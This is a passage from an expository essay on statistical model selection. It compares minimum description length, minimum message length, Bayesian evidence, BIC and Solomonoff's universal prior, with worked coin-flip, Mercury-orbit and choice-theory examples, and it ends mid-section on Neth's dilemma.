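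Prequential coding resembles cross-validation, in which a researcher fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. In both, the model predicts data that was not used to fit it. But in prequential coding, the forecaster predicts each item exactly once and never uses later items to predict earlier ones.

### Wallace's minimum message length

Chris Wallace and David Boulton published a similar method, minimum message length (MML), in 1968, ten years before Rissanen's first paper on MDL. MML always uses a two-part message, so it selects a family and parameter values together.

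Wallace and Rissanen differ mainly in how they design the code. Wallace started with a prior expressing the researcher's beliefs about which hypotheses are probable, and designed the code to minimize the expected message length under that prior. Rissanen wanted a code that limits the regret for every possible record. He rejected the assumption that the data come from any true distribution, and treated noise as whatever remains to be encoded once we have chosen a model. On this view, calling data noisy means only that our current models don't compress them, and a better model might.

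MML and Rissanen's MDL often give similar results in practice. MML is useful when a Bayesian needs a single answer. For example, a biologist who wants to know how some species are related can learn little from a weighted mixture of many family trees. Because the prior in MML represents a belief, a short message can mean that a hypothesis is probable, whereas a short code length in MDL does not mean this.

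### Testing MDL on theories of choice

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, tested MDL on two economic theories of how people value lotteries. Each theory predicts the certain payment a person would consider as good as a given lottery. In his version of Expected Utility, the value of a payoff x is (ω + x)^α, so an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has a lot. In Dual Theory, people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities, treating a probability p as exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ).

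Expected Utility and Dual Theory each have two parameters. In Expected Utility, α and ω both affect how sharply the value of money levels off, so their effects partly overlap. In Dual Theory, γ changes the shape of the probability distortion and δ changes its overall height, so the theory can fit many more patterns.

Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory. Each contained valuations of 50 lotteries, with random noise added. He then fitted both theories to every data set and recorded how often each of four criteria selected the theory that had produced the data:

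| Theory that produced the data | AIC | BIC | Cross-validation | MDL | Parametric complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% | 2.7 bits |
| Dual Theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 7.4 bits |

AIC and BIC, two widely used criteria, add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how badly a model fits. AIC's penalty per parameter is fixed, while BIC's is equivalent to ½ log₂ n bits and ignores the integral in Rissanen's formula. Expected Utility and Dual Theory have the same number of parameters, so AIC and BIC could separate them only by fit. Dual Theory was flexible enough that in about half of the cases it fit noisy data generated by Expected Utility better than Expected Utility did. MDL added 4.7 more bits to Dual Theory's total than to Expected Utility's, which was enough to correct this.

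The choice of lotteries also affects how flexible a theory is. In another simulation, Cueva gave each theory a single parameter and used only payoffs between 0.3 and 0.7, instead of 0 to 1. The curvature of the value of money makes little difference over such a narrow range, so Expected Utility's complexity fell from 3.6 bits to 0.3. When Expected Utility had produced the data, MDL still selected it in 99 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for AIC and BIC and 56 percent for cross-validation. Researchers can calculate the complexity before they collect any data, so they can check whether an experiment will favour one theory.

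These simulations are a favourable test of MDL, because one of the two candidate theories always produced the data. With much more noise, MDL also made a characteristic error, often selecting Expected Utility when the data came from Dual Theory. Dual Theory is more flexible, but its better fit no longer made up for its extra bits.

With real data, we can't check whether a criterion has selected the right model. Cueva reanalysed the choices of 179 people in an earlier experiment and found that MDL most often selected a model with one parameter for distorting probabilities (86 people), while cross-validation most often selected a model with four parameters (78 people). The result depends partly on the minimum amount of noise Cueva allowed. The amount of noise was a parameter in these models, and their complexity would be infinite if the noise could be arbitrarily small, so he set a minimum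 based on how finely the experiment had measured people's valuations. With a lower minimum, MDL would have penalised extra parameters even more.

The best model in a set may also fail to compress the data. A second reanalysis used data from 96 people who had each chosen one of eight strategies in a game about cooperation, so a code that uses no theory takes 3 bits per person. When Cueva treated the five theories he compared as exact rules, they all needed more than 3 bits, and the best needed 3.2. When he allowed for random errors in people's choices, the best theory needed 2.7 bits. In that theory, people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

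### "What good are simple models of a complex world?"

In 1996, the machine learning researcher Geoffrey Webb raised the concern that preferring simple models seems to rest on a false assumption about the world if the processes that produce our data can be arbitrarily complicated.

Grünwald replies that preferring simple models is a strategy for small samples, and gives the example of fitting polynomials to noisy data. Second-degree polynomials can fit only a small share of the patterns that a small, noisy sample might show, so a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. The best-fitting one will probably predict new points about as well as it fits the old ones, even if the true curve isn't a polynomial. A researcher who chooses from polynomials of every degree can always find a perfect fit, so the fit is almost no evidence of how well the curve will predict new points.

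Grünwald adds that if the true curve is y = eˣ for x between −1 and 1, MDL will choose polynomials of higher and higher degree as the sample grows, and they will come as close to the curve as we like. A researcher who believed the true curve was a simple polynomial would have no reason to expect the degree to keep rising.

This is a good answer to Webb's question, but it's an argument for penalising flexibility in general rather than for measuring it in bits. Grünwald points out that other successful methods for choosing among models of any complexity, including AIC, also trade fit against complexity. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, a page of research notes last updated in 2025, calls the idea very appealing but expresses doubt that MDL does much better in practice than other penalties. Cueva's simulations are evidence that MDL sometimes does much better when model families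 have the same number of parameters but differ in flexibility.

Grünwald's defence is also weakest when none of the candidate models is true, which is the situation Webb had in mind. In 2004 he and John Langford constructed classification problems of this kind in which MDL keeps overfitting, by choosing models that are too complex, however large the sample becomes. Webb's objection would suggest the opposite error. Grünwald and Roos confirm that both MDL and Bayesian methods can perform poorly when every candidate is wrong, even if some are useful. Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi had proposed modified versions of MDL that avoid the problem in classification, but their criteria no longer correspond naturally to the length of a code.

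## How Bayesian evidence penalises flexible models

Minimum description length adds bits to a flexible family's total because one code has to serve all its members. Bayesian statisticians arrive at a similar penalty from the rules of probability. They give each family a prior probability before seeing the data, then revise it with Bayes' theorem. For two families A and B:

posterior odds of A against B = (evidence for A ÷ evidence for B) × prior odds of A against B

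The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. The evidence for a family M, or its marginal likelihood, is the probability that M gives the data D, averaged over the family's parameters θ:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The prior p(θ) describes how plausible each parameter value was before the data arrived. If we pick a parameter value at random from the prior and then generate data from the resulting hypothesis, the evidence is the probability of getting exactly the data we observed. A single hypothesis has no parameters to average over, so its evidence is the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

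### One unit of probability for all possible records

For the record of 1,000 flips with 530 heads, the fair coin has evidence of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the family of all coins, suppose that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior). Its evidence is then 530! × 470! ÷ 1001!, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁰²·¹. Encoding the record therefore takes 1,000 bits with the fair coin and about 1,002.1 with the family, and the Bayes factor is about 4.2 in favour of the fair coin. Someone who started with even odds between the two should now be 81 percent sure that the coin is fair.

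Under the uniform prior, the family gives every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 the same probability, 1 in 1,001. The fair coin concentrates its probability near 500 and gives 530 heads a probability of about 1 in 240. The family gives a higher probability than the fair coin to any count below 460 or above 540, so it must give a lower probability to the 81 counts in between, because probabilities add up to 1. At 700 heads, the evidence favours the family by a factor of about 2¹¹⁴.

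The physicist David MacKay argued in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) that complex models are "automatically self-penalizing". A simple model makes a limited range of predictions, while a more powerful one spreads its probability over more possible data sets. If both models could have produced the data, the simple model has the higher evidence.

Wrinch and Jeffreys took a different approach in 1921, giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities. Fowlie (2026) recounts in *It's all in your head* that E. T. Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980 noticed that the evidence tends to penalise an unneeded parameter even when both models have the same prior probability.

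### Mercury's orbit

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) applies the argument to a dispute over Mercury's orbit. (William Jefferys is not the Harold Jeffreys who worked with Wrinch.) Mercury's closest point to the sun moves slightly further each century than Newton's theory could explain. In 1921 the astronomer Charles Lane Poor, who did not accept relativity, gave the excess as 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with a standard deviation of about 2. Einstein's theory predicts 42.9 and has no adjustable parameters.

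Each rival explanation had a quantity that astronomers could adjust to fit the excess, such as the mass of an unseen planet or the amount of matter in a ring around the sun. Jefferys and Berger combined these explanations into one "fudged Newtonian" theory. Its prior for the excess was a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50 because a much larger effect would have visibly disturbed the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars.

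Einstein's theory gives the measured value a probability density of 0.16 and the fudged theory gives it 0.0056, a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of Einstein's. The fudged theory could have matched 41.6 exactly, while Einstein's missed by 1.3. But the fudged theory could have matched an excess of 20, or a shift of 30 in the opposite direction, just as easily.

The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every possible width. The Bayes factor in favour of Einstein never falls below 27.76. A prior that is too narrow gives almost no probability to values near 41.6, and one that is too wide spreads its probability too thinly. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides, the odds for Einstein are still at least 15 to 1. A prior with a peak near 42 would bring the odds close to even, but nobody working from Newton's theory had a reason to choose one before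 the measurement.

### The Occam factor

The evidence can be separated into a measure of fit and a penalty. As the bias varies, the probability of the record with 530 heads rises to a sharp peak at 0.53 and falls away again. The Laplace approximation replaces this peak with a bell curve that has the same height and the same curvature at the top. If θ̂ is the parameter value at the peak and A is the curvature there, then:

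ln [P(D | θ) p(θ)] ≈ ln [P(D | θ̂) p(θ̂)] − ½A(θ − θ̂)²

The area under a bell curve of this shape is its height times √(2π/A), so:

P(D | M) ≈ P(D | θ̂) × p(θ̂)√(2π/A)

The term P(D | θ̂) is the probability the best-fitting hypothesis gives the data. The rest is the Occam factor, a name MacKay took from the physicist Stephen Gull. For n coin flips, A is n/(θ̂(1 − θ̂)), or about 4,014 here. The uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so the Occam factor is √(2π/4,014), or 0.0396. The best-fitting coin gives the record 6.05 times the probability that the fair coin does. Multiplying 6.05 by 0.0396 gives 0.24, which again favours the fair coin by 4.2 to 1.

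For a uniform prior, MacKay interprets the Occam factor as the width of the parameter range that is plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width that was plausible before. The 1,000 flips shrink the plausible range of biases to about one twenty-fifth, a penalty of 4.7 bits. The penalty is greatest for a parameter that could have taken many values beforehand but needs a very precise value to fit the data.

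With k parameters, A becomes a matrix of curvatures and the Occam factor becomes p(θ̂)(2π)^(k/2) ÷ √(det A).

The Laplace approximation can fail badly when the data fit several separate parameter values equally well. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give an example in which the data depend on a parameter w only through sin(w). Widening the prior on w brings in more values that fit equally well, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The approximation includes only one of the resulting peaks in the posterior, so its estimate keeps falling as the prior widens.

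### The Bayesian information criterion

Each new observation adds roughly the same amount of curvature, so A is about n × I(θ̂), where I is the Fisher information from Rissanen's formula. In bits, the Laplace approximation then becomes:

−log₂ P(D | M) ≈ −log₂ P(D | θ̂) + (k/2) log₂ n + [½ log₂ det I(θ̂) − (k/2) log₂ 2π − log₂ p(θ̂)]

The part in square brackets does not grow with the sample size. Dropping it leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Statisticians usually write it in natural logarithms and multiply it by two. For the record with 530 heads, the BIC gives 997.4 + 5.0 = 1,002.4 bits, close to the exact 1,002.1.

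BIC's penalty ignores the prior and everything about the model family except its number of parameters. Lotfi and colleagues add that the fit term tends to dominate in practice, so BIC often selects models that are too flexible.

### When evidence and description length agree

An ideal code for the data has length −log₂ P(D | M), so each prior gives one of the universal codes that MDL allows. For 530 heads, the code from the uniform prior is 4.7 bits longer than the code from the best-fitting coin, and the normalized maximum likelihood code is 5.3 bits longer.

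Most of the difference disappears if the prior is proportional to √(det I(θ)), known as Jeffreys's prior. The part in square brackets then becomes log₂ ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ − (k/2) log₂ 2π, and the whole penalty matches Rissanen's formula for parametric complexity. So evidence and MDL agree, up to an error that vanishes as the sample grows, if the prior is Jeffreys's, the integral is finite, and the best-fitting parameters are not at the edge of their range. For the coin, Jeffreys's prior gives the same predictions as the prequential forecaster who started with half a head and half a tail, which is why that forecaster's total came so close to normalized maximum likelihood.

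At the edge of the range, the penalties differ even in large samples. For 1,000 heads in a row, they are 5.3 bits with normalized maximum likelihood, 5.8 with Jeffreys's prior and 10.0 with the uniform prior.

MacKay saw "no advantage in MDL" and recommended approximating the evidence directly, which is reasonable for someone who has a prior they believe. Rissanen's approach was for people without such a prior, who can use Jeffreys's prior to limit regret without claiming anything about which coins are common.

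### What goes into the calculation

The 4.2 to 1 result for the fair coin depends on the prior over the parameters, but not on a belief that simple families are true more often than flexible ones, because the calculation started from equal odds.

Giving two families equal odds also doesn't mean treating their individual hypotheses equally. The fair coin gets a probability of ½ to itself, while all the biases between 0.52 and 0.54 share a probability of 0.01. This is reasonable for coins, because we have reason to think many of them are fair. In other cases, the choice of families to compare can introduce an undefended preference for a special value.

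Model families can't all get equal prior odds either. The hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to produce exactly the observed sequence always has evidence of 1. MacKay calls this kind of hypothesis the "Sure Thing", a name he credits to Jaynes. He answers that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. This is right, but it means that we need the models' prior probabilities, as well as the evidence, to rule out a model designed after seeing the data.

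### How wide should the prior be?

With MDL, the record with 530 heads favoured the family over the fair coin once the family was restricted to biases between 0.45 and 0.55. With a uniform prior over that narrower range, the evidence also favours the family, by about 2 to 1.

Fowlie shows the same dependence with Harold Jeffreys's example of the distance an object falls in a given time. One law is quadratic, s = ut + ½at², and the other adds a cubic term, ct³. Fowlie compares them on four measurements, using a bell-curve prior for c with a standard deviation of 50 metres per second cubed. The evidence is a product of successive predictive probabilities, so each measurement contributes a factor. The factors favour the quadratic law by 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, or about 120 in all. The third is the largest because the first two measurements determine u and a fairly well, so the quadratic law predicts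 the third measurement precisely, while the cubic law still has an undetermined coefficient.

Whether 50 is a sensible prior width depends on what the cubic term represents. If the object is a sheet of paper that flutters as it falls, large values of c are plausible and the full penalty applies to the cubic law. If c represents a possible change in the strength of gravity over time, we already know it must be tiny, so the prior should be much narrower than 1. The two laws then make almost the same predictions, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. Fowlie adds that someone with a strong reason to believe that gravity changes should still favour the cubic law, by giving it higher prior odds.

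Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, works out how far the choice of width can matter. The data are n measurements with a standard deviation of 1. One hypothesis is that their true mean is exactly zero, and the other gives the mean a bell-curve prior with its centre at zero and standard deviation τ. If the average of the data lies z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is:

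√(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

The width of the prior can change which model the Bayes factor favours. With 50 measurements and z = 2, a prior width of 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, which slightly favours a non-zero mean, while a width of 1.5 gives 1.47, which slightly favours a mean of zero. Lovric proves that for any result that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, some prior width makes the Bayes factor favour a mean of zero.

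I don't think the reversal itself matters much, because Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 are both too close to 1 to be persuasive. At z = 3, the preferred model would change only if the width exceeded 12.7. Lovric's example with 5,000 measurements and z = 1.96 worries me more. There the Bayes factor rises from 0.62 at a width of 0.05 to 20.7 at a width of 2, a 33-fold increase.

When the prior is already much wider than the data require, each doubling of its width lowers the log evidence by about one bit per parameter. One bit rarely matters when the data strongly favour one model, as with Mercury, but doubling all the widths in a model with a thousand parameters can lower the log evidence by a thousand bits.

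Several statisticians recommend showing how the Bayes factor depends on the prior. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) proposes reporting it as a function of the prior instead of as a single number. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that reporting guidelines regularly call for such checks, but that they can take a prohibitive amount of computation for complex models.

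### The Jeffreys–Lindley effect

Bayesian evidence can also conflict with significance tests, and the conflict grows with the sample size. In each row of this table, the number of heads is two standard deviations above half, so a significance test of a fair coin would give all three records a p-value of roughly 5 percent. The odds use the uniform prior on the bias.

| Flips | Heads | Odds for the fair coin | Standard deviations needed to favour the family |
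|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 11 to 1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 108 to 1 | 3.7 |

The best-fitting coin makes each record about 7.4 times as probable as the fair coin does, regardless of the number of flips, n. But the range of biases that fit about that well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The Occam factor shrinks with it, so the odds for the fair coin grow in proportion to √n.

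Dennis Lindley published this as a paradox in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that Harold Jeffreys had explained it repeatedly from 1935 onwards and thought any sensible measure of evidence should behave this way. In the table's last row, the share of heads is 0.501. The uniform prior gives only a 0.2 percent chance to a bias within 0.001 of one half, so a result that close would be a strange coincidence if the bias could be anything.

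I find this defence convincing, provided that the uniform prior fairly represents what the alternative predicts. Someone who thinks biased coins are only slightly biased might use a uniform prior between 0.49 and 0.51. The odds in favour of the fair coin after a million flips then fall from 108:1 to about 2:1.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that replacing an exact value, such as a coin bias of 0.5, with a small interval does not materially affect the paradox. This answers the objection that no real coin has a bias of exactly 0.5. Wagenmakers and Ly go further, arguing that the paradox needs only a sceptic whose prior lies more tightly around zero effect than the proponent's.

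*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses a prior that treats all effect sizes within a wide range alike. The Bayes factor stays constant as the sample grows, until the best-fitting effect is near the edge of the range. This delays the conflict without removing it. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) takes the conflict as a reason to change the threshold. It finds that the best threshold, in standard deviations, grows with the sample size n as √(log n), as does the last column of the table. It concludes that neither Bayesian nor significance testing is at fault.

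No such adjustment helps if the prior has infinite width. As the prior widens, the evidence for the flexible family falls towards zero whatever the data are, so the comparison ends up favouring the simpler hypothesis. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats this as a problem within Bayesian statistics itself. Flat priors over an unlimited range often work well for estimating a parameter but are of little use for deciding whether it belongs in the model.

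### Evidence and prediction

Like a prequential code length, the evidence scores how well a model predicts each data point from the earlier ones. A model that predicts badly at first and very well later can therefore have low evidence, even if it would predict future data best.

Lotfi and colleagues showed that the evidence can favour a simple model that predicts worse than a flexible one. They drew 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a family of such curves with nine frequencies to one with three. Only the larger family contained the true curve, and it fitted much better. But the natural logarithm of the evidence was 53.8 for three frequencies and 28.9 for nine, so the evidence favoured the wrong family by a factor of about 65 billion. When the researchers varied the number of points, the larger family predicted new points better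 from about 50 points onwards, but the evidence favoured the smaller one until there were 297.

The prior caused the trouble because it gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, although the true coefficients shrank quickly with frequency, to a standard deviation of 1/81 for the ninth. With a prior whose standard deviations shrank in the same way, the nine-frequency family did well at every sample size. Both versions had the same number of parameters, so the penalty had come from the predictions that the old prior implied.

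Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the evidence measures how probable the data were before the model had learned anything, which is usually not what people choosing a model for prediction want to know. They suggest using the conditional marginal likelihood instead, which leaves the early predictions out of the score. When they scored only the predictions made after the first 85 points, the nine-frequency family led by 28.9 to 11.45.

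The evidence has a mixed record with neural networks, which learn by adjusting a very large number of parameters. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) found a good correlation between evidence and performance on new data when the models were well matched to the problem. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation to estimate the evidence for 25 network designs that classify images. With a narrow prior on the parameters, designs with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on new images. With wider priors the relationship reversed, although the width of the prior had little effect on accuracy.

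Searching for a better prior can restore the relationship between evidence and performance, and MacKay advised researchers to look for new models when the two disagree. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this search can lead to overfitting. A prior that puts nearly all its probability on the best-fitting parameters is a less obvious form of the Sure Thing hypothesis, and it leaves the evidence no flexibility to penalise. When they used a small neural network to set the centre of the prior by maximising the evidence, the model overfitted the data and gave overconfident predictions elsewhere.

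*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a reply to Lotfi and colleagues, argues that the conditional marginal likelihood is close to cross-validation and that all these measures can fail to identify the model that will predict best. It also argues that the full evidence is rarely the right choice for selecting models, and recommends against assuming beforehand that all models are equally probable.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the penalty for a different reason. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), a public exchange with MacKay, he writes that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he is using, and that bigger models need bigger prior distributions. The nine-frequency example supports his view because the larger family needed a better prior, and removing six of its frequencies would have made its predictions worse.

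## A universal prior that favours short programs

Bayesian evidence depends on a prior, and a researcher normally has to choose one for each problem. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematics of program length, proposed a single prior for all of them. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program could produce, and more to the patterns that short programs produce. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) quotes the standard textbook's suggestion that the proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past.

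### Random bits on a universal computer

Solomonoff's construction uses a machine that reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits, which it can never erase. Someone flips a fair coin to choose each input bit. The universal prior M gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), where the sum runs over the programs p that make the output begin with x.

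The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to the end of one already in it.

A toy machine shows how this works. It reads one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine prints 1s forever, and if the bit is 1, the machine copies the rest of its input to its output. The output begins with ten 1s if the first input bit is 0, which has probability ½, or if the first eleven input bits are all 1, which has probability 1/2,048. Any other ten-bit string can only come from copying, so it has probability 1/2,048, about a thousandth of the probability of ten 1s. After ten 1s, the chance that the next bit is also a 1 is 2,049/2,050.

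Unlike the toy machine, Solomonoff's machine is universal. Its first input bits can describe any other machine, which it then imitates on the bits that follow. A program can therefore specify a probability distribution as well as a fixed pattern. To imitate a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, the machine reads a description of that coin and then turns further fair flips from its input into biased ones.

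Short programs get more weight because random coin flips are more likely to produce them, even though simplicity is not an explicit assumption. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more, so the probabilities that the next bit is a 0 and that it is a 1 can add up to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff described a way of rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1.

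### What the mixture guarantees

Feeding random bits to a universal machine amounts to averaging over all the laws that a machine can follow. If law i gives the record x the probability μᵢ(x), and w(i) is the law's weight, then

M(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and M(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

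The code built on the mixture is therefore never more than −log₂ w(i) bits longer than the code built on law i, for a record of any length, whether or not law i produced it. By the same reasoning, averaging nine coins added at most log₂ 9 bits. If the description of a 0.7 coin takes 50 bits, the universal prior encodes the record with 700 heads in at most 881 + 50 = 931 bits, even though it was not designed specifically for biased coins.

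The guarantee is more striking for fixed patterns. Suppose a 200-bit program prints the binary digits of π. A forecaster who uses the universal prior then loses at most 200 bits in total over all the digits. The forecaster loses at least one bit whenever they give the correct digit a probability of ½ or less, so this can happen at most 200 times.

When a computable law of chance produces the data, the forecasts converge to that law's probabilities with probability 1. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared errors of all the forecasts add up to at most K × ln 2 ÷ 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the law. For a 100-bit law the total is at most 35, even over an infinite sequence. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a sequence that alternates between the decimal digits of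 π and digits drawn at random. The forecast probabilities approach 1 for each correct digit of π and one in ten for each possible random digit.

### A constant that can be larger than the data

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own universal prior. The invariance theorem limits how much these priors can differ. Machine A can run any program written for machine B if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates B's instructions. If the interpreter takes c bits, the shortest program for a string on A is at most c bits longer than the shortest on B. Since c does not depend on the string, for two fixed machines the difference in program length per bit of data approaches zero as the data grow.

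But anyone who has the data first can choose a machine that suits the data. Take a patternless record of a million bits. We can build a machine that prints this record if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would. The new machine is also universal, and ordinary programs are only one bit longer on it, but the patternless record now has a one-bit program. The invariance theorem still holds, but the interpreter for the new machine is about a million bits long, so the theorem's bound is uninformative for this record.

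The forecasts vary just as much. If one machine's special program prints the record and then a 1, and another's prints the record and then a 0, the first machine's universal prior makes a 1 almost certain to come next, while the second's makes a 0 almost certain. Solomonoff's guarantees hold for both machines.

With more data the two sets of forecasts will usually come to agree, because both converge to the true law if that law is computable. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) wrote that any two universal priors converge in this way. In his 2026 chapter he adds that every pair has some sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. Solomonoff spent years looking for a non-arbitrary choice of machine, but in his later writings he accepted the choice as a subjective part of the prior.

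### Choosing a single hypothesis

Solomonoff's forecasts combine all the laws, and the best forecast can differ from that of the most probable law. In an example from Vitányi and Li, there is a 2/3 probability that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3, and a 1/3 probability that it is 2/3. The most probable law gives heads a chance of 1/3, but the best forecast is the average weighted by probability, 4/9.

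Someone who wants a single hypothesis can still use the universal prior by giving each hypothesis H the probability 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length of its shortest program. The most probable hypothesis after seeing the data D is then the one with the smallest K(H) − log₂ P(D | H). Vitányi and Li compare this with "ideal MDL", a version of minimum description length that picks the hypothesis with the smallest K(H) + K(D | H), where K(D | H) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given H as an extra input.

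Both methods charge the same amount for stating the hypothesis, so they can differ only in what they charge for the data. Vitányi and Li prove that they agree, up to a small error, if the data are random relative to the hypothesis. This means that no program can use some further regularity to describe the data in far fewer bits than the ideal code built on the hypothesis. (The hypothesis must also be typical of the prior, but every hypothesis is typical of the universal prior.)

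A thousand heads in a row are not typical of a fair coin. The ideal code based on a fair coin needs 1,000 bits to describe them, but a program of perhaps 20 or 30 bits can print them. The Bayesian calculation counts the full 1,000 bits against the fair coin and rejects it. Ideal MDL counts only the length of the short program, which doesn't depend on the coin's probabilities, so the fair coin looks about as good as a coin that always lands heads. Vitányi and Li avoid this by restricting ideal MDL to hypotheses for which the data are typical.

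Data are very likely to be typical of the law that produced them, so the restricted version of ideal MDL usually agrees with Bayesian inference. But if a fair coin landed heads every time, the restricted version would pick the coin that always lands heads, while a Bayesian whose prior favoured the fair coin strongly enough would still pick the fair coin. Vitányi and Li warn that ideal MDL can choose a simple false hypothesis over a complex true one when the data happen to look too regular.

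### Where the reliability comes from

The convergence theorem seems to justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg finds the argument suggested in many writings and sets it out as follows. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, because they give more probability to data with short programs, and they are reliable in essentially every case. Therefore predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

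"Essentially every case" here means every case in which a computable law produces the data. Sterkenburg's reply in 2016 relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that the predictors that come from feeding random bits to universal machines are exactly those that come from listing all the computable laws (including those that may stop printing), giving each a positive weight by any computable rule, and averaging. A Bayesian mixture over such a list converges to the true law whenever that law is on the list, whatever positive weights it uses. Restated in these terms, the argument is that predictors which assume a computable law are reliable when the law is computable, and it no longer refers to simplicity.

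Sterkenburg adds in the 2026 chapter that shorter programs need not even get more weight. Suppose the input bits come from a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty 1s then has a weight of 0.12, while a program of ten 0s, though half as long, has a weight of one in ten billion. Feeding these biased bits to suitable universal machines produces exactly the same set of predictors as feeding them fair bits. So a predictor that seems to favour short programs can equally be described as favouring programs with many 1s. Under either description, it is reliable because it gives every computable law at least a fixed fraction of its probability.

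The mixture bound is tighter for simple laws. With fair flips, −log₂ w(i) is the length of the law's description, so the predictor learns simple laws from fewer data. But with any set of weights, the predictor learns the most heavily weighted laws fastest. Weighting by length is a good choice if the world's laws are mostly simple, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they are.

Sterkenburg still defends Occam's razor as a method, on grounds from learning theory. His complaint is that Solomonoff's theorem adds nothing to that defence.

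### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 2016 Sterkenburg thought the theory might support a claim about how people predict instead of one about nature. There is little reason to believe that nature can only follow computable laws, but it is plausible that people can only use computable methods of prediction. If so, the mixture of all such methods would do nearly as well as any method that anyone could devise, even in a world that no program could describe.

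However, people can't use the mixture itself. Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a purely logical system of induction. For any forecaster that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one the forecaster considers less probable, or 0 in a tie. Since a computer can run the forecaster, it can also produce this sequence. But the forecaster never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, so it never learns the pattern.

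For example, take the forecaster that predicted coin flips by starting with half a head and half a tail on record. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its first forecast is a tie, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of ¼, so the second bit is 1. The next forecast is a tie again, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The forecaster does no better than guessing, even though the pattern is simple. A more sophisticated forecaster would detect the alternation, but the same recipe would produce a more complicated sequence that defeats it.

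So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can calculate it exactly. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 and found what looked like a compromise. A program can approach M(x) from below by running ever more programs for ever longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The mixture therefore meets a weaker standard of computability, and it is at least as good, up to a constant, as anything else that meets that standard.

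However, a forecast is a ratio, M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). As the estimates of the two numbers improve, their ratio can go up or down, so a person who stops the calculation at any point cannot know how close the result is to the true forecast. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that the forecasts fail even the weaker standard. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using them must decide when to stop improving the estimate and issue a forecast. If a computer can apply the stopping rule, the procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails by Putnam's argument. If no computer can apply the rule, neither can a person. In 2026 he concluded that there is no universal method of prediction.

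### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. These methods usually limit the length and running time of the programs. Defenders of the theory answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by arguing that different universal priors give increasingly similar predictions as data accumulate.

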